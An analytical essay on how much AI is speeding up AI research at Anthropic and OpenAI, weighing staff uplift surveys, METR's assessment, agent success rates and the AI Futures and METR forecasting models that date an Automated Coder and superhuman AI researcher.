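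His own guess for Mythos Preview was a labour speed-up of about 1.55x, far below 4x. Overconfidence like that in METR's first trial would explain only part of the difference, since dividing 4 by 1.5 still leaves about 2.7. Staff may also have answered a looser question, such as how long their current tasks would take without AI.

Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's claim that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40x if the observed uplift was 4x. He thought that about 5x would be enough, and that the AI Futures Project's model would imply about 8x. Anthropic uses a doubling of progress as a threshold in its safety policy, so if its estimate was too high, it could cross that threshold long before it expected to.

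Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the uplift from Anthropic's code output instead of its surveys. The company had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies an uplift above 2x for researchers from coding agents alone. In the simplest version of his model, coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI and the other half did not speed up, so the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. After allowing for less useful code, he estimates about 2.5x.

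Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who objected that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that about half the code might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.7 times as much useful code as before, and Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. Kwa replies that wordy code can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to 8 times the old level by mid-2026.

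Kwa's stronger argument is that researchers choose how much to code. If code had become quick to write but was of little use without more human work, they would have spent their time on other things, and the total amount of code would not have grown eightfold. With the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found, AI would have to make coding about 270 times faster in his model to produce that much code. This is hard to believe, so either research at Anthropic depends less on human steps than public software does, or staff write a lot of code that isn't worth their time. The second explanation is quite plausible because code is now so easy and enjoyable to produce.

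The table applies Greenblatt's formula to the different figures, with computing power held fixed.

| Labour speed-up | Source of the figure | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | Greenblatt's guess for April 2026 | 1.2x |
| 2.5x | Kwa's estimate for mid-2026 | 1.4x |
| 4x | Anthropic's April survey | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | Uplift needed to double progress | 2x |
| 12x | Anthropic's October polls | 2.9x |

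METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which allows a rough check on the uplift staff reported. If AI caused all of that acceleration, the formula implies an uplift of about 5x, less than half the staff figure. METR thinks other causes contributed, which would make the uplift lower. But even 3x would be about twice Greenblatt's April guess. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so sceptics of the surveys probably underestimated the effect.

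## AI research: what models do inside the laboratories, and where their judgement falls short

Staff polls are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research, but the laboratories also record their models' scores, the tasks their agents attempt and the cost of running those agents. Outsiders had seen very little of these records before autumn 2026. Since then, METR has published an assessment of Anthropic's internal data, and OpenAI has published two reports on its own agents.

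### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi, they saw test scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that agents had done alone. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data altogether.

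In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it heavily redacted METR's roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell how much AI contributes.

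The full evidence might not have settled the question either. In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project hold the headline estimate that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

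The main public support for that estimate is the 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's index scores (interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Rodriguez, METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a figure near two. This makes a statistical fluke unlikely, but it doesn't resolve Toby Ord's objection that one unusually large training run lifted the scores, since that run affects most versions of the calculation. METR's staff say they relied mainly on the redacted evidence, which made them take the estimate more seriously.

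METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI. By Redwood Research's formula, the uplift would then be about 4x, a third of what staff reported in October.

The public evidence for the 80% figure is weak. The acceleration seems to start in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which weakens the evidence from timing. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that METR didn't think any of these could explain why it lasted, but most of METR's reasoning is redacted.

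METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated real effects. For example, Anthropic's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster, even though models have begun to solve famous open problems. The estimate could also be too high, because the index favours tasks that software can check, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow start would exaggerate the acceleration without changing the current pace, so it would affect forecasts that assume AI will keep multiplying the pace, but not those that simply extend today's pace.

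Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the statement was only just true. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

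### Spending as a rival explanation

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* summarises a different account by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports similar doubts from researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves. Some said the public evidence was thin, and others pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

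METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which seems to contradict this, but companies also buy computing power for experiments and for running agents. If extra computing power for experiments were the whole explanation, Redwood Research's formula implies that Anthropic would need nearly eight times as much of it to double its pace, even before allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. This makes it doubtful that experiments explain all of the acceleration, but they could explain a fair part of it. The redactions prevent outsiders from checking.

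Some of the disagreement may also come from how each side classifies the same work. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of copies of Claude on research problems, an economist may record higher spending on inputs, while METR credits the result to AI. These descriptions can both be correct, but they have different implications for 2027 and 2028. If the acceleration came mainly from more computing power, its pace will depend on how long Anthropic's budget can keep growing. If the quality of the models matters more, each new model should add to the pace even on a flat budget.

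METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. The finding removes one reason to expect a slowdown before late 2027, but it does not cover 2028.

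A lack of bottlenecks doesn't imply runaway growth. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI's help could double the pace of progress once without each new model adding enough to double it again.

### What agents complete at OpenAI

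OpenAI publishes more detail than Anthropic about the work its agents do. For its first report, on 6 September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. In OpenAI's November update, which covers March to October, the rate of success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

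The results behind those averages vary widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The figures for the broad categories cover August to October.

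| Work | Type | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Specific task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Specific task | 72% |
| Communication | Broad category | 69% |
| Analysis | Broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Specific task | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | Specific task | 29% |
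| Writing code for the systems that run models | Specific task | 25% |

Agents do best at reading and reporting, and worst at building things that other work depends on. Their lowest score is for writing the code that runs a company's models, although programming is the field where benchmark results look strongest. This code has to fit into a large existing system and work efficiently there, which few benchmarks require.

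The increases in success rates since March may not come entirely from better models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned what agents are good at and chose tasks accordingly, success rates would rise even with the same model. But the September report found that researchers were delegating longer and more ambitious work over time, which would lower success rates. OpenAI has not separated the two effects.

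The rate of success without help also understates how useful agents are to a researcher who supervises them. In the months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If that proportion still held in October, and OpenAI's revised method is comparable, the 35% success rate without help would imply an overall success rate of at least 70%. The overall rate is more relevant to how much AI speeds up researchers today, though the 35% rate is a better measure of how close OpenAI is to doing without them.

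In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates suggest that agents can sometimes do such tasks, but far from reliably. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

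Researchers still use the agents heavily. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. In a survey, the median respondent said that keeping the agents for three months would be worth giving up 40% of the team. That figure would have to be 100% at Cotra's parity milestone, where losing the AIs would hurt more than losing all the people.

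This activity has not yet clearly accelerated OpenAI's results. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and the two versions of the index may not match exactly. However, much of the growth in agent use came after May, and models take months to develop. If agents speed up OpenAI's research as much as METR thinks they speed up Anthropic's, the index should start to rise noticeably faster in the first half of 2027.

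Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development work that Claude leads under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the data in a comment that thezvi quotes. He expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

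That forecast depends heavily on the assumed curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% late that year, close to Todd's dates. An S-shaped curve, which is how new technologies often spread, would have passed 50% by October 2026. That looks too fast, because staff told METR around then that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Tasks also differ in difficulty, and Claude presumably took over the easier ones first.

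### Do real tasks last minutes or hours?

Ramez Naam thinks forecasters badly overestimate what agents can do on real work. He compares the 80% time horizons inferred from recent models' index scores with the length of task at which agents inside the companies succeed 80% of the time, which is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

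The benchmark-based estimates are about six hours for Google, 41 times its own figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its own. Naam expects the gap to keep widening because OpenAI's 80% length grew slowly from June to October. If he is right, a forecast that extends METR's trend to date the arrival of Automated Coder could be years too early.

Part of the gap comes from METR's use of outside contractors, who may need up to ten times as long as someone who already knows the code. A task that takes a contractor three hours could take a company researcher 18 minutes. Dividing by ten reduces Naam's gaps to about fourfold at Google and threefold at OpenAI. This may overcorrect, because OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take and doesn't specify someone who knows the code.

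The two measures also define success differently. METR's software checks whether an agent's work meets a fixed specification, while a researcher can reject working code because it is hard to maintain or doesn't serve its intended purpose. METR's *Notes* reported in March that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark.

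Stricter standards shorten an agent's time horizon most when the required success rate is high. Suppose that 15% of real tasks fail regardless of length, because the request was unclear, the tools broke or the researcher wanted something else. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then complete 94% of the others. If the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, as Mythos Preview's results imply, the 80% horizon becomes four times shorter, while the 50% horizon becomes only about 1.4 times shorter. Combined with a tenfold difference in context, a fourfold effect would explain Google's entire gap. It would explain less of OpenAI's gap, because Naam has already corrected OpenAI's figure for some of these failures.

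OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check on whether the gap is widening. The table shows the results of fitting METR's formula to the March and October rates. The fit assumes that tasks in the two groups take 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
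|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80% success, the calculation supports Naam, because the October figure matches his and the horizon hardly grew. At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months that METR measured on its own suite. The best models' horizon on METR's suite was about 18 times as long as the October figure at 50% success, and the tenfold correction for context would remove most of that difference.

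The 80% row is also much less certain, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. If OpenAI's agents had completed 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, their 80% horizon that month would have been under six minutes, and it would have nearly tripled by October. Naam's estimates should be steadier than this one because he works from OpenAI's monthly charts. But four months of data are too little to establish that the gap will keep widening, especially since researchers kept changing what they delegated during that time.

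Naam's view of the present is better supported, because full automation depends more on the 80% figures than on the 50% ones. An agent working without supervision has to get many steps right in a row, and at 80% success per step it completes five in a row only about a third of the time. The 50% figures are the better guide for work that a researcher checks along the way, and they have grown almost as fast as the benchmarks.

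### Tests of research judgement

People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. High-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents write. When the company asked its researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from, the pretraining researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. One said that Codex had identified key insights, and another said that his idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

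These accounts rely on memory, and people may give themselves too much credit, but they fit the researchers' other complaints. Infobae reports that staff found the agents short on "research taste" and prone to low-quality work that needed close review. Still, one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Models also did poorly when METR had them design evaluations and score philosophical arguments, which supports the same conclusion. Neither task has an answer key that reinforcement learning could use. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, so judgement may not be improving at the same pace.

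METR has also tried to measure research ability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps.

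METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to calculate that people needed about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains distinguishable from random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while people would have gained about 4% for the same money. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

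The agents' best results came cheaply, and further spending brought smaller gains. If the $3,300 horizon belongs to Opus 4.8, that model got about 1.3 of its 1.5 points from the first third of its budget. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. He found many of the ideas not very original but praised one clever optimisation by GPT-5.5. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The estimate draws on the whole history of the contest, while the agents started from code that people had already improved 78 times. If gains had become harder to find by then, the comparison is unfair to the agents. Models released since September may do better.

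Poor judgement matters less when testing an idea takes little time or compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions entirely because they could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. People working on the NanoGPT speedrun had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so an agent that tests ideas quickly is useful there even if it can't tell in advance which ones are bad. But a full NanoGPT training run takes under two minutes, while some changes to a frontier model show their value only in a training run so large and expensive that a company can afford few of them. Researchers still have to choose which changes to test that way, and models are not yet much help with that if OpenAI's staff are right about the agents' research taste.

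## Models that turn measured trends into dates

To get a date from a measured trend, a forecaster has to decide how the trend will continue and what level counts as the milestone. The AI Futures Project makes both decisions explicitly in its AI Futures Model, which anyone can rerun online with their own inputs. The project bases some of the model's 33 parameters on data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

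### How the AI Futures Model works

The central quantity is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a company uses ten times as much computation, and its new algorithms need half as much for the same result, its effective compute grows 20-fold. In the August 2026 version of the model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index starts at 161 and initially rises by 15 points a year.

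The authors set the growth of computing power in advance. The efficiency of the algorithms, S, comes from research:

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

The exponent β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Research effort depends on how many experiments a company can run and on its research taste, meaning how well it chooses experiments and learns from them. AI first increases the number of experiments by taking over a growing share of the coding, but this helps less and less because experiments also need computing power. Later, AI's research taste surpasses that of the company's weaker researchers and then its stronger ones. The extra research makes the algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more of the research.

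A one-time boost to research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose research effort were growing just fast enough to keep S growing fivefold a year, and AI suddenly doubled that effort. The growth rate of S would double at first. With β at 0.65, it would fall to 1.4 times the old rate after six months and 1.2 times after a year, because the company would have used up the easier ideas sooner. AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. The project's earlier model, from the time of *AI 2027*, left out this effect.

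Once AI does all the coding, the outcome depends mostly on research taste. If each doubling of effective compute brings more than β doublings of taste, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of AI's uplift faster than the last. This happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's inputs from December 2025. In his median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. Superintelligence could still follow within several years because computing power also keeps growing.

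Davidson and Houlden had earlier studied this loop by itself in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They held computing power constant and assumed that AI had already automated AI research, so their model describes what might happen after that point but gives no date for reaching it.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The forecast also depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The original method for estimating this was to extend the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached a chosen length. In December 2025 Kokotajlo was unsure whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to reach 100 years. Those lengths are about ten doublings apart, or almost three and a half years at four months per doubling.

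The shape of the trend matters even more. The authors expect AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so they prefer a curve that bends upward towards infinity. When Kokotajlo replaced this curve with a plain exponential and kept his other December inputs, his date for Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Thomas Kwa found that changing the parameter that controls the bend could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

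In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift. The leading AI company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index, so they extrapolate that relationship to estimate the annual revenue of a company that has just built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company devotes to customers. They assume revenue is now growing fivefold to sevenfold a year, so a tenfold error in the revenue target would move the date by 14 to 17 months.

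They give most weight to coding uplift because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of what time horizon or revenue would correspond to one. They also expect uplift to grow more like a plain exponential, so the disputed bend matters less. They acknowledge that uplift is harder to measure than time horizons.

### The uplift calculation

The simplest version needs three inputs. The quantity that grows exponentially is uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means that AI adds nothing:

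months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

In August, Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20x. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
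|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.5x | 26 | October 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Target of 10x | 16 | December 2027 |
| Target of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters most because the wait equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. Halving the present benefit of AI adds only one doubling, or five months. The full model's median target is 32x. Kokotajlo used a lower target because the full model omits the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that people do more efficiently.

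The doubling time is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x in April 2026, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the subject of the April survey, was above the company's long-term trend. The two figures are also hard to compare, since the first is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly.

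As a check, going from 1.25x in September 2025 to his own figure of 2x in August 2026 means uplift minus 1 doubled twice in eleven months, or once every 5.5 months. But METR's trial from around the same time as the first survey found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x. If the true starting figure was 1.1x, uplift minus 1 has doubled every 3.3 months, and the date for Automated Coder moves from July 2028 to October 2027. The forecast therefore shifts by nine months depending on whether AI was making engineers 10% or 25% faster in September 2025, and nobody measured uplift precisely enough to tell.

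A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised the more basic objection that a company could speed up its programmers by any factor and still produce nothing without them, so a speed-up doesn't show that it could lay them all off. The objection holds in the simplest case, where AI does its share of the tasks almost instantly and people do the rest. A 20x uplift then means that people still do 5% of the original work, and the work stops if they leave.

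The full model avoids this by making the automated share follow an S-shaped curve that would level off at 105%, so AI can do every task at some finite level of capability. That assumption is plausible, but uplift measured while people still do much of the work can't show how hard the last few tasks will be to automate.

### The dates in August and November

The full model gives Kokotajlo an earlier date than the simple calculation, mainly because AI speeds up research along the way and uplift grows faster as full automation approaches. Each author also uses judgement to adjust the model's output. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for Automated Coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down.

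| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland again pushed his dates later in case the model had missed something. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. But he saw one reason for earlier dates in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste on tasks where software can check the answer.

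METR's report on Anthropic then led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecasts within days. In the revision, published on 10 November, they all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a harder milestone than Automated Coder, will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to thezvi. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

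They take METR's estimates to mean that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They explored several explanations for the miss but came to no strong conclusion, and they produced new dates in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line, with research taste as the target | July or September 2027 |
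| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming a runaway in software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

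The first method is the most informative because it gives a 2027 date without assuming that automation will speed up progress any further. A reader who doubts the intelligence explosion can still get an early date by accepting that the recent pace is real and will last another year. However, that pace is hard to translate into research taste, which nobody has measured well on open-ended work.

The last method is the least convincing. In the median simulation that passes the filter, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, but that autumn OpenAI's staff credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind the company's new models. The date moves later if the filter also requires a speed-up of 1.2x in May, because growing from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November is slower than is typical of the simulations that reach 1.7x in November.

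Filtering also treats a noisy estimate as a fact. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large in 80% of cases where it was real and in 10% of cases where it wasn't. A forecaster who started at 4% should then move to 25%, a big change but well short of certainty. Someone who thinks the model was wrong can reasonably go higher, but should then hesitate to use its simulations to predict what comes next. The 1.7x figure may also be too high. dprkay fits Anthropic's scores with a one-off jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.5x.

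### METR's simpler model

Kwa's own model, published in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. It does without time horizons and treats coding and research taste as one kind of work. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, depends on effective compute E:

f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)^v

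E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation follows capability. AI does a fraction f of the tasks in almost no time and people do the rest, so uplift is 1 / (1 − f).

Simple algebra connects this to Kokotajlo's calculation. If uplift is 1 / (1 − f), then uplift minus 1 is f / (1 − f), the left side of the equation. Uplift minus 1 is therefore a power of effective compute, so it doubles at regular intervals when effective compute grows at a steady rate. That is a good reason to extrapolate uplift minus 1 rather than uplift, and it puts both models on the same scale.

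Kwa assumed that each year software efficiency was growing fivefold and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. With his range for v, uplift minus 1 would double every 5 to 14 months, with 9 months in the middle. Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end of that range.

| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | 20x uplift | 100x uplift (99% automation) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Kokotajlo) | March 2028 | March 2029 |
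| 9 months (middle of Kwa's range) | Early 2030 | Late 2031 |

Both rows start from an uplift of 1.5x in January 2026, within Kwa's range of 1.33x to 2x, and leave out feedback. In Kwa's full simulations, which add feedback, diminishing returns and slower growth in computing power after 2029, automation reaches 99% in 2032. So most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from a stricter milestone and different assumptions about how much automation each gain in capability brings, and fairly little comes from the extra complexity of the AI Futures Model.

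Kwa chose mostly conservative assumptions. He assumes that AI never automates everything, that capability never grows faster than exponentially without faster growth in its inputs, and that extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another. In most of his simulations, research output still grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. He argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody slows it down. In his model, a later date requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

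That is a strong conclusion for a model that nobody can test on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Kwa acknowledges this problem. Evidence since February fits the faster half of his range better. From 1.5x in January, nine-month doublings would have brought uplift to about 1.8x by mid-2026, but Kwa's later estimate for Anthropic at that point was about 2.5x.

### What could slow progress down

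Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later doubted them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that much of Anthropic's acceleration may come from extra computing power for experiments, a possibility METR did not rule out. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power, so it would be odd if Anthropic had not. By Greenblatt's formula, twice the expected computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

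That would explain nearly a third of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, measured on a logarithmic scale. To explain half, experiment compute would have to be almost three times its expected level. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute matters about as much as AI uplift, which is possible but requires a very large increase in spending. If he is right, part of the speed-up that the forecasting models attribute to AI came from chips, and the models overestimate how much the next generation of AI will add.

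Tadepalli also tests the uplift figures by working out what they imply. In his first explainer, a labour uplift of 7x was enough to account for AI's part in the acceleration. But if research output grows with the square root of headcount, as the AI Futures Model assumes by default, speeding everyone up sevenfold raises output as much as having 49 times as many people. This implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

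OpenAI's survey of its researchers gives a much lower estimate. The median respondent would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, that implies an uplift of only 1.3x and about 10% faster progress. The survey is useful because a trade-off is harder to exaggerate than a multiple, but its baseline is GPT-5.2 rather than no AI, so it leaves out any speed-up that researchers already had in late 2025. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is somewhat higher than 1.3x.

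Google DeepMind's recovery gives him another reason for doubt. If better internal models gave OpenAI and Anthropic a compounding lead, a company with weaker models should have fallen further behind, but Gemini 4 has brought Google back near the top of public benchmarks. This is weak evidence against the idea that a small advantage in research automation quickly becomes decisive, because outsiders can't compare the companies' best internal models and following is easier than leading.

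The step from SAR to TED-AI may be the weakest part of the early forecasts. The AI Futures Model describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research but think that general ability will have to wait for data from other fields. An AI that designs excellent training methods would still need to learn whether a legal strategy or a medical treatment worked, and those results can take years. METR's report covers AI research at one company, so it has no bearing on this dispute.

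Slow progress on data could also delay the earlier milestones. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress on data keeps up with progress on algorithms, and Lifland expects that modelling data separately would make his dates a bit later. Halstead worries that AI's honesty and judgement may improve more slowly than its technical skill. Engineers would then spend more of their time checking its work, which would slow the growth of uplift.

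Retraining also takes time, and a better training algorithm doesn't improve the AI researchers until the company trains a new model with it. Until August, the AI Futures Model left out this delay, so it made takeoff (the period from Automated Coder to superintelligence) too short. Its developers wrote that they might have missed other delays of this kind. To allow for them, Halstead gave a 25% chance that the step from Automated Coder to TED-AI must take at least six months.

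Repeated delays don't necessarily add up, however. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the latest takeoff model to test a rule that companies must wait before using each new AI model for research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because the company keeps using its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In the takeoff model, retraining time can therefore slow takeoff without stopping it. Real companies might lose more time, because Mythos suggests that some successive AI models differ by more than a small step.

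### When several methods agree

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date in August, and this made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the dates in his head, but this offers only limited protection against choosing a result in advance, because he had been forecasting these milestones for years and knew roughly which inputs led to which dates. The authors acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously influenced their inputs, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

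All three methods also use the same model to calculate when a company will reach the level of effective compute they set for the Automated Coder. If that model overestimates how fast computing power grows or underestimates how fast ideas run out, all three dates will be too early. Agreement is also easier to reach because forecasters can choose the targets. Moving the uplift target from 10x to 40x shifts the simple calculation by more than ten months, and the targets for time horizon and revenue are vaguer.

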